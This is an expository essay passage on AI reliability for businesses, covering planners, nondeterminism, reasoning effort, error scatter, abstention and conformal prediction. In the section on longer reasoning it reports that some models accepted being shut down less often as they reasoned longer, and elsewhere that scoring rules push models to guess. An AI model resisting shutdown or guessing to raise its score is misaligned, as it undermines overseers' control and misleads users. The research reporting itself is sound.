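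The planner's guarantee still holds despite this defeat, because it never covered how many problems the planner would solve. When a planner runs out of time or memory, it returns nothing, so the user knows it has failed, whereas a language model can return a plan that looks fine but doesn't work. Corrêa and colleagues caught such plans with a separate validator, which checks plans as a proof checker checks proofs.

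The two systems also fail in different places. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) asked systems to build one tower from blocks buried in many other towers. The planners hit what the researchers call a hard wall at about 25 blocks in the final tower. Gemini 3 Pro solved some problems with more than 100, but its failures were scattered among its successes. It solved about 58% of the problems overall. The researchers describe its plans as matching the shortest possible, although they also report that it solved only 21% of the problems optimally. A manager can plan around a size limit by sending larger problems elsewhere, as with Agent B in the first section, but scattered failures are more like Agent A's.

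### The case for demanding guarantees

In *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, Carchidi uses the 2024 results to argue that the AI industry has lowered its standards. Carchidi writes that engineers once kept working on a system until it performed at an expected level, but companies now release models that everyone knows will sometimes fail. In a fuller version, *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026), Carchidi says that a guarantee requires both accuracy and consistency, and calls for the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in systems that combine machine learning with explicit rules, for uses where failures could hurt people.

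Carchidi argues that it is odd to say o1-preview can plan when its results collapse as the problems grow and Fast Downward guarantees correct plans. To the objection that Fast Downward only plans, while o1-preview can also write an essay or explain a contract, Carchidi replies that this accepts the lowered standard.

This answer is about what should be called a "plan", which doesn't help a buyer much. A shop that receives complaints by email can't use the planner Fast Downward until somebody turns each email into a formal problem, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step. If the formal description leaves out that a bridge is closed, the planner can return a route across it that is correct according to the description. Carchidi accepts that rule-based systems are dependable only in narrow fields, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi has conjectured that, in general, broader scope comes with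 less certainty.

Carchidi's larger point still holds where a field really is narrow and failures are serious. A firm that schedules lifts and already has a formal description of its buildings would be foolish to use a language model, since the planner is cheaper, solved more of the test problems and doesn't return invalid plans. Blocksworld has an even simpler solution, a short program that puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers, moving each block at most twice. The program would work for any number of blocks, with no limit at 25, but it couldn't schedule lifts.

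### Fixed workflows and fixed formats

A firm can also put the rules in ordinary software that surrounds the language model. In a fixed workflow, this software sets the order of the steps and calls the model only for certain ones, such as classifying an email or drafting a reply. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) contrasts this with agents, which choose their own steps, and recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability. The drawback, familiar from human offices, is that a customer whose problem fits no category gets stuck.

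*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a more structured way of planning, in which language models, in either a fixed or a flexible sequence, work through a formal description in PDDL instead of writing the plan directly. On four sets of planning problems, the small model GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% unaided and 91.6% with this method. The standard deviation between the four sets fell from 23.2 percentage points to 1.6, so a user could predict its success on one set fairly well from its success on another. Gemini 3 Flash already averaged about 97% unaided and gained almost nothing. The larger GPT-5.4 gained a lot, which suggests that a buyer can't tell from a model's size whether it needs the extra structure.

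Restricting a model's output format gives a stricter guarantee, but only about the format. Suppose a program needs an order as a product code, a quantity and a date. Before the model picks each piece of text, the software works out which pieces the format allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model then can't produce a malformed order unless it reaches its length limit before finishing. When OpenAI introduced this feature in August 2024, it reported that training alone had brought a model to 93% on its tests of complicated formats, and that the restriction raised this to 100%.

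The guarantee covers only the format, so a quantity of 500 is accepted even when the correct quantity is 5. The restriction may also make the content worse, because a model that has to fill in a form immediately cannot reason first. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that strict formats lowered models' scores on reasoning problems, though they sometimes helped with classification. Letting the model reason in ordinary text before it fills in the form probably avoids much of the loss.

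### Setting randomness to zero

Some users set a model's temperature to zero, hoping to get a machine that follows a fixed rule. Some models don't allow this, and Corrêa and colleagues had to run GPT-5, for example, at a temperature of 1. Rabanser and colleagues found that even at zero, repeated runs can differ.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

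The team argues that the main cause is a chip adding numbers in a different order when the server is handling more requests at once. They rewrote the main calculations to keep the order the same however busy the server was, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the best version of the new method took 42.

The operator can get exact repeatability from the same model by using about 60% more computing time. This helps an engineer reproduce a fault or an auditor rerun a decision, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. The differing answers about Feynman's birthplace were all correct, because Queens is in New York City, and a thousand identical answers could all have been wrong.

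Exact repeatability makes Agent A resemble Agent B, since each request now always succeeds or always fails. About one in ten still fails, and the owner gets little of B's advantage, because changing one word in a customer's message can turn a success into a failure.

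## Spending more time on each task

Extra computing time can make a model's output exactly repeatable, but extra time can also go into the task itself. A bookkeeper who adds up a column slowly usually makes fewer mistakes than when rushing, with no change in ability. An employer can often get either slower, more accurate work or faster, less accurate work just by asking, which makes time the clearest way to adjust human performance.

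Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) traces research on it in decision-making back to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by response time. Researchers have since found the trade-off in monkeys, in bumblebees and in ants looking for a new nest.

### How caution buys accuracy

The leading explanation grew out of a method for inspecting goods. An inspector deciding whether a batch contains too many defective parts could test a fixed number of them, or test them one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop, and no method with the same error rates needs fewer tests on average.

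The drift-diffusion model treats a quick human decision in much the same way. Someone judging whether dots on a screen are moving left or right adds noisy evidence to a running total that starts at zero. The total moves towards the correct answer at an average rate v, called the drift, but noise of size s pushes it back and forth. The person gives one answer if the total reaches +z and the other if it reaches −z. A cautious person sets these boundaries further apart, so a short run of misleading noise is less likely to determine the answer.

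*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gives the resulting error rate and average decision time:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{1+e^{2vz/s^2}}, \qquad \text{decision time} = \frac{z}{v}\tanh\left(\frac{vz}{s^2}\right).$$

In the table, v and s are both 1, and time is in arbitrary units. The last column shows the error rate if the person must answer after exactly that much time, whatever the total is by then.

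| Boundary z | Error | Average decision time | Error with a fixed time for every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 4% |

Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 cuts errors from about 12% to about 2% and makes decisions take two and a half times as long. Moving it from 2 to 3 adds nearly as much time as the first move did but cuts errors by only another 1.5 percentage points.

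A fixed time does worse in every row because it cuts off decisions that need longer and wastes time on those that are already clear. If this also holds for slower work, an office that allows ten minutes for every file will make more mistakes than one whose staff close the clear files early and spend the saved time on the rest.

The drift is the part of the model closest to ability. If it halves, a person can still reach the same error rate but needs four times as long. A less able worker can therefore match a more able one's accuracy on such decisions by taking much longer. Slowness isn't always a sign of lower ability, though. Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Diffusion Decision Model*, report that older adults often take in evidence of the same quality as younger ones, but respond more slowly because they set wider boundaries and take longer over steps such as pressing the key.

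How much caution is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a worker earns a point for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and needs one unit of time to move on to the next case. With v and s at 1, the worker earns the most per unit of time with a boundary of about 0.4, which gets 31% of cases wrong, so an employer who pays this way encourages careless work.

Researchers disagree about whether people maximise their reward per unit of time. Heitz cites experiments in which they came close, while Ratcliff and colleagues found that people didn't. They give the example of two students in a two-hour exam, one of whom gets 60% in one hour while the other gets 80% in two. The first student gets more marks per hour, but the second gets the better grade.

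### Why accuracy levels off

People's accuracy levels off below 100% even when they take more time, although the formula predicts that with enough time they could make errors as rare as they liked. One explanation is that the quality of the evidence varies from case to case. On a memory test, for example, people remember some words much more strongly than others, and their attention varies.

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff built this into the model in 1978 by drawing the drift for each trial from a bell curve with mean v and standard deviation η. On some trials the drift is then negative, which means that the evidence favours the wrong answer. Waiting for more of it only makes the mistake more certain. As the boundaries move apart without limit, accuracy approaches the share of trials with a positive drift,

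$$\Phi\left(\frac{v}{\eta}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With v at 1, the ceiling is 97.7% if η is 0.5 and 84.1% if η is 1. The high water level at Three Mile Island was misleading evidence of this kind, and staring at the same gauge for longer would not have helped the operators.

Variable drift also explains why wrong answers are often slow, since weak evidence takes longer to reach a boundary and more often reaches the wrong one. Critics call the assumption ad hoc because it adds randomness without explaining where it comes from. In *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026) tried to replace the randomness with measured causes, including features of the words and recordings of brain activity, using memory tests that 132 people took over 20 sessions. These causes accounted for a lot of the variation in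 drift, but the model still needed almost as much randomness as before. The team concluded that something else also causes slow errors. One candidate is that people settle for less evidence the longer a decision takes.

So the ceiling is better established than its cause. Sun and colleagues note that memory experiments have found similar ceilings. An employer can't remove such a ceiling by allowing more time, but may be able to raise it with better evidence, such as a clearer scan or a second gauge.

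### Telling people to hurry or to take care

*Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* tested how instructions affect caution by telling 30 people to favour speed and another 30 to favour accuracy as they judged whether they had seen items before. The team fitted the model to their answers and used the distance between its boundaries as the measure of caution. That distance was 0.09 in the speed group and nearly double, at 0.17, in the accuracy group.

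The instruction also had two effects it wasn't supposed to have. It raised the time spent on everything except the decision from 0.54 to 0.67 seconds, and it lowered the drift for new items from 0.17 to 0.09. In the simple formula, errors depend on drift multiplied by boundary, so for new items the wider boundary and weaker drift would cancel out almost exactly. Group averages and a general bias towards answering "seen before" make this calculation rough, but it shows that wider boundaries alone don't prove better work.

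Other experiments give a cleaner result. In *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks*, telling children to be accurate made them gather more evidence before deciding (wider boundaries) but didn't change how quickly they gathered it (drift). In *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, people judging differences in visual contrast answered faster and made more mistakes under time pressure.

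The contrast experiment also found that among answers that took longer than about 0.6 seconds, the slower ones were less accurate, both with and without time pressure. This is compatible with the trade-off because asking someone to take more care improves their answers overall, but at any given level of care, the cases that take longest tend to be the hard ones. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* shows in simulations that variable drift is enough to produce this pattern, even if the person's caution never changes. So if a clerk spends an hour on a ten-minute file, a manager has reason to check the file, but the delay isn't evidence that the clerk should have hurried.

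All of this evidence comes from decisions that take a second or two. Ratcliff and colleagues distinguish these from long deliberation, such as choosing which car to buy, so an employer can't use the formulas to estimate how many errors an extra day of work on a contract would prevent.

### Reasoning effort as a setting

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers let users choose how much reasoning they do. Some offer low, medium and high effort, while others accept a maximum number of tokens. The setting doesn't change the model's weights, so users pay for more or less work from the same system.

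When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it published the model's scores at each level of effort on the AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Effort | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.0% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 79.6% | 76.8% |
| High | 87.3% | 79.7% |

The step from low to medium added about 20 points in mathematics and 6 in science, and the step from medium to high added less than half as much in each. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger reasoning budgets improved performance on GPQA for o3-mini, its successor o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The gains depend on the kind of work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning helped far more with text than with images.

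The effects of longer reasoning also depend on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before special training, their accuracy collapsed when they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length, to 76.5%. A version that was also penalised for overthinking reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, about two sentences, so a model that has learned to use longer reasoning doesn't always need it.

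### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. In one setup, they asked for a larger or smaller reasoning budget, though the models followed these requests only loosely. In the other, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question, and compared those with the shortest and longest reasoning.

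In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then sees up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, and then has to answer how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with the code. With five statements, DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and it improved with a larger reasoning budget when the distraction was code.

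In their written reasoning, the models considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them. A familiar puzzle could also mislead them. One prompt mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Some models recognised the birthday paradox and began solving that instead. Adding irrelevant statements sometimes helped, because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

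In another task, closer to office work, the models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem. A firm may therefore get more from providing a few worked examples than from paying for more reasoning.

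The results were less clear for logic puzzles that involve matching people with houses, jobs and so on. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, Opus 4 improved with more reasoning, then got worse, then recovered. When the models chose their own length, longer answers were generally less accurate. As with people, this may be partly because hard cases take longer. But the researchers compared answers to the same question, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation, that some questions are harder than others.

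Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, they found that accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The models they tested date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The study shows that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

Reasoning length can also change behaviour unrelated to accuracy. As reasoning increased, the share of Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being shut down fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. A firm that has tested a model at low reasoning effort therefore can't assume that the results still hold at high effort.

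### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The *Hot Mess* researchers asked what kind of mistakes models make when they reason for longer. They split error into bias and noise, as Kahneman and colleagues did for human judgments, and call the squared noise variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error incoherence":

$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

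For their coding tasks, they scored each automatic test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error is 1 − p. Applying these formulas to whole tasks gives the following results for the agents from the first section and a much weaker agent.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
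|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 90% chance on every task | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Agent B: always solves the same nine in ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak agent: 5% chance on every task | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Hägele and colleagues ran Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. In every setting, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To control for difficulty, the team split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, and split the runs of each programming task by number of actions. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

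Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. A long answer is therefore a warning sign when the model chose the length itself, but this is not a reason to lower the effort setting. The same was true of the slow answers in the contrast experiment.

Model size had no consistent effect on how scattered errors were. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest ones. The team also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error), so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner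 than they learned to reach it reliably.

The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### Objections to the "hot mess" result

Critics objected most strongly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary use it suggests confusion, but a model can score close to 1 on this measure while making almost no mistakes. If its variance is one in a thousand and its squared bias is one in a million, 99.9% of its error comes from variance. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. In the table, the weak agent likewise looks far more coherent than Agent A. A model that improved from a 5% to a 95% chance of success on every task would appear nineteen times as incoherent. Critics added that unpredictability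 can be deliberate, as when a good poker player bluffs at random.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion, adopted the narrower term "error incoherence", and toned down some of their claims about future systems. In their revised summary, they say they measure what errors look like, not how often they occur. They also describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent, after critics had complained that the paper emphasised the cases in which larger models scored worse. They still maintain that the mix of errors matters, because a model whose failures are scattered is less likely to pursue the same wrong aim every time.

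Harder questions don't necessarily explain the main finding, as another objection claims. Models reason for longer and make more mistakes on hard questions, but this doesn't guarantee that their errors will be more scattered. If a model has the same chance p of passing every test, its error incoherence equals p, so harder tests would lower it. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question also controls for question difficulty.

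That comparison leaves open a subtler version of the objection. Some questions have only one or two answers that can be defended in a few lines, but several that a longer argument can make look plausible. Long answers to those questions would vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out, because nobody assigned the lengths at random. There is good evidence that longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, but not that the length causes the scatter.

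Total error matters more to a firm than how much of it is scattered and how much is consistent. The split still helps in choosing a remedy, since asking a model several times and taking the most common answer can reduce scattered errors but not consistent ones.

### Where people and models differ

For both people and models, the first extra second or step up in effort prevents many errors, later ones prevent fewer, and some errors remain however long the person or model takes.

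People and AI models differ in how safe it is to ask them to spend more time on a task. In the diffusion model of human decisions, wider boundaries, which require more evidence before a choice, never make a decision worse as long as the evidence favours the right answer. Someone watching moving dots also keeps receiving fresh evidence. A model that reasons without tools has only the original prompt and whatever it has written so far. An early mistake becomes part of the material it works from, which may be why the irrelevant numbers did more damage as the reasoning grew longer. For quick, simple judgments, "take your time" is usually good advice to a person, but it may help a model, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on the task.

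An owner can compare effort settings by running the model on the same thousand cases at each one and measuring the errors and the cost. If high effort prevents ten more errors per thousand jobs than medium effort and costs $50 more, each avoided error costs $5, which is cheap for an insurance claim but probably too much for sorting email.

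## Declining to answer

Some of a worker's answers will be wrong no matter how much time the worker takes. A careful bookkeeper deals with this by passing doubtful invoices to someone else. An AI model can do the same if it, or software around it, can tell which answers are doubtful. Researchers call this selective prediction. The operator keeps the same system but accepts lower coverage, the share of cases it answers, in return for fewer errors among those answers.

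### Trading coverage for accuracy

Selective prediction needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise declines. An operator who tries every threshold gets a curve of error against coverage, the share of questions answered. The curve's shape depends on the system's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

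Suppose a model attempts 100 questions and gets 80 right. If discrimination is perfect, every right answer gets a higher confidence score than every wrong one, so the model can decline the 20 lowest-scoring questions and make no errors. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, declining 20 questions removes about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The remaining 80 answers include about 16 errors, so the error rate stays at about 20% however many questions the model declines.

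Real systems fall in between. If r₀ is the error rate when the system answers everything, c is the coverage, and d is the share of declined answers that would have been wrong, then

$$\text{error} = \frac{r_0-(1-c)\,d}{c}.$$

If the model declines 20 of 100 questions and would have got 12 of those 20 wrong, d is 0.6. Coverage falls from 100% to 80%, and the error rate on the questions it answers falls from 20% to 10%.

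A weaker model that gets only 40 questions right has much less to work with.

| | 80 of 100 right | 40 of 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 20% | 60% |
| Error rate after declining 20, no discrimination | 20% | 60% |
| Error rate after declining 20, perfect discrimination | 0% | 50% |
| Most questions it can answer without error | 80 | 40 |

Still, a weak model that can tell which of its answers would be wrong can be safer than a strong one that can't. If both answer 40 questions, a weak model with perfect discrimination makes no errors, while a strong one with none makes about eight. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* suggests that recognizing when to decline may be easier for small models. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This would be a good reason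 to choose a less capable model if small models really did decline in such cases.

To compare the accuracy of models that can decline to answer, researchers have to compare them at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly and the second 8%. But the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest of.

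### A score that makes guessing unprofitable

Most AI tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help, as in most school exams. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such tests lead models to guess rather than answer "I don't know", because developers choose and tune models by their scores. It proposes telling the model in advance that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence, while "I don't know" still scores zero.

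If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. A mistake loses one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75% and nine at 90%. (The 2025 paper prints two for 75%, but its formula gives three.) Some human exams are scored in a similar way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

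A business can work out its own threshold for letting a model answer. Suppose a wrong reply to a customer costs a shop $50, and passing the question to a clerk who always gets it right costs $5. If the model has probability p of being right, letting it reply costs $50 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $5 only if p is above 0.9. The shop should set the threshold at 90%. If mistakes cost $10, the threshold would be 50%.

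An accuracy score can favour a model that makes more errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

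### How frontier models handle penalties

The same researchers gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025. They told the models how much credit they would earn for declining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty of zero, one, three or nine points for a mistake. Raising the credit made the models decline more often.

But all four models still scored below zero at penalties of three and nine, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of nine means more than 10% of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though the instructions made it worth answering only above 90% confidence. At a penalty of three, it means more than 25% were wrong.

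Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check in which a model answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed. When they stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. On the ordinary test, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, such as the years in which a particular person was vice president, so these error rates are a poor guide to routine office work. The four models also have successors that may do better. Still, on this test, even models among the best available could not be relied on to decline when they should have.

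### Why the dial grips poorly on small models

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) did this with eleven models that can run on a laptop, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

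The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated, but only because they were more accurate. The smallest models stated almost the same confidence as the largest, so their confidence did not reflect their lower accuracy.

The models' confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Shen measured the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, which is 50% if the scores are useless. It was close to 50% for models with under 2 billion parameters, and only 63% to 66% for the best. High accuracy didn't guarantee useful scores. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence scores were almost useless for finding the other 11%.

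An owner can correct overconfidence by checking past answers and relabelling the scores, so that "95% sure" becomes, say, 40%. The new scores match how often the answers are right, but they rank the answers in the same order. Any threshold on the new scale therefore selects the same answers as some threshold on the old one, so the curve of error against coverage stays the same.

Shen also tested whether such scores could support a guarantee. For each combination of model and test, Shen used 200 questions with known answers to look for a threshold score above which the error rate would stay within a set limit, with 95% confidence. Shen found one for only three of the 22 combinations when the limit was 20%, and for none when it was 10%.

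| Model and test | Coverage allowed at the 20% limit | Actual error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The two models that qualified on science did so mainly because they were accurate enough to answer nearly everything. The failures at 10% are partly due to the small number of test questions. A model that gets 16 of 200 wrong has an observed error rate of 8%, but its true rate could easily be above 10%. With more questions, the best model might have qualified.

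A model can also check its own answers. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had small models choose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. The probability a model gave to "true" was its confidence score. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same two tests.

| Model and test | Error, answering all | Error, answering 80% | Error, answering 50% | Coverage at 20% error | Coverage at 10% error |
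|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, science | 39.8% | 27.1% | 12.1% | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| 1.5B, science | 50.8% | 43.1% | 32.1% | 26.2% | 9.6% |
| 7B, misconceptions | 47.1% | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.5B, misconceptions | 56.1% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |

On the science questions, the larger model can usefully lower its error rate by declining to answer some of them, while the smaller model can do this much less effectively. On the misconceptions, neither can get its error rate down to 10% without declining practically everything. This makes sense, since a model that gives a common myth as its answer will probably confirm it when asked to check.

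Size is only part of the explanation. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as chance at judging its own answers. TinyLlama, the smallest model in the study, tended to be more confident in its wrong answers to the misconception questions than in its right ones, so raising the threshold would have removed the better answers first. Models can also sometimes do better without a second check. The 7B model could answer 35% of the misconception questions at 20% error when it chose and ranked answers by the total probability it gave to their wording, compared with under 1% when it used the second check.

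Both studies tested Qwen2.5 7B. With Phalod's method of choosing answers, the model had an error rate of 39.8% on the science test, which fell to 12.1% after it declined half the questions. In Shen's study, the model simply picked a letter, and its error rate was 12.1% with every question answered. The sets of questions weren't identical, but having the model pick a letter seems to have lowered the error rate as much as letting it decline half the questions.

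### Training a model to decline

A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers afterwards. One such method, TruthRL, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalises declining. Zhang and colleagues compared it with filters at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), using three models and three sets of factual questions.

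TruthRL had lower error rates than the filters, mostly because the training also taught the models to answer better. When a filter used the probability of the answer's wording, 59% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. A better filter, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much they differ in meaning, raised this to 85%. The figure for TruthRL was 84%.

The researchers therefore trained models only to be accurate, then added a filter. Average error was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8 to 9 points lower than with two other ways of training models to decline. The operator could also still adjust the filter's threshold. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained with different rewards, so a firm that later wanted fewer errors would have no comparable setting to adjust.

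These results favour making the model more capable and then letting it decline. They also show that distinguishing right answers from wrong ones more accurately can let a system answer more questions with a lower error rate. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues left a 14-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a separate checker on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. Compared with a filter based on the model's own judgment, the checker raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate from 23% to 14.5%.

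The improvement didn't carry over fully to new material. On a different set of questions, the checker still did better than the original filter, but a system that declined everything would have scored higher than either. A firm that sets a threshold using last year's invoices can't assume it will work for this year's contracts.

### Conformal prediction

A system can also hedge by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method for making such a list long enough to include the right answer with a chosen probability.

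Suppose a firm uses a model to send each complaint to one of five departments, and wants the model's list of possible departments to include the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. The firm takes 99 past complaints for which it knows the right department, and notes the probability the model gave to that department each time.
2. It sorts these 99 probabilities and finds the tenth lowest.
3. For each new complaint, it lists every department to which the model gives at least that probability.

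The guarantee holds if the new complaint comes from the same source as the old ones, because the probability given to its right department is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The list misses the right department only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens 10% of the time. In general, a firm with n past cases that tolerates a miss rate of α sets the cutoff at the probability ranked α(n + 1) from the bottom, rounding down.

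This argument holds even if the model is poor. With a strong model, the tenth-lowest probability might be 45%, so no list would have more than two departments. With a weak one, it might be 4%, and most lists would have four or five. A model that gave every department 20% would list all five every time, which would satisfy the guarantee but help no one. Huang (2026) writes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that conformal prediction can give any trained model a formal guarantee, but that the lists tend to be uninformative if the model is poor.

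A less capable model can therefore have the same guarantee as a more capable one, but not a better one, and somebody has to choose from its longer lists. Huang's thesis also describes a compromise in which a small model handles the cases where its decision should match a large model's and passes the rest to the large model.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so errors can exceed the limit if the mix of work changes, as with Agent B. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this with a related method that sets a threshold for declining. When the mix of questions changed moderately, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds for different groups of questions eliminated the violations on the science test for the two more accurate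 models, in 500 trials, but the models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder test, one of these two models declined every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

A system that may decline to answer can avoid all errors by declining every question. Two mathematical results concern how much capability it must give up to avoid errors. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. In the paper, a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline. It is trusted by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person can prove a solution.

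The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. It uses an accurate system A that judges whether computer programs eventually stop, and a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer or declines to answer, G stops at once.

1. A can't reply that G stops, because G would then run forever and A would be wrong.
2. G therefore stops.
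3. Anyone who trusts A can follow these two steps and so prove that G stops, but A can never report it.

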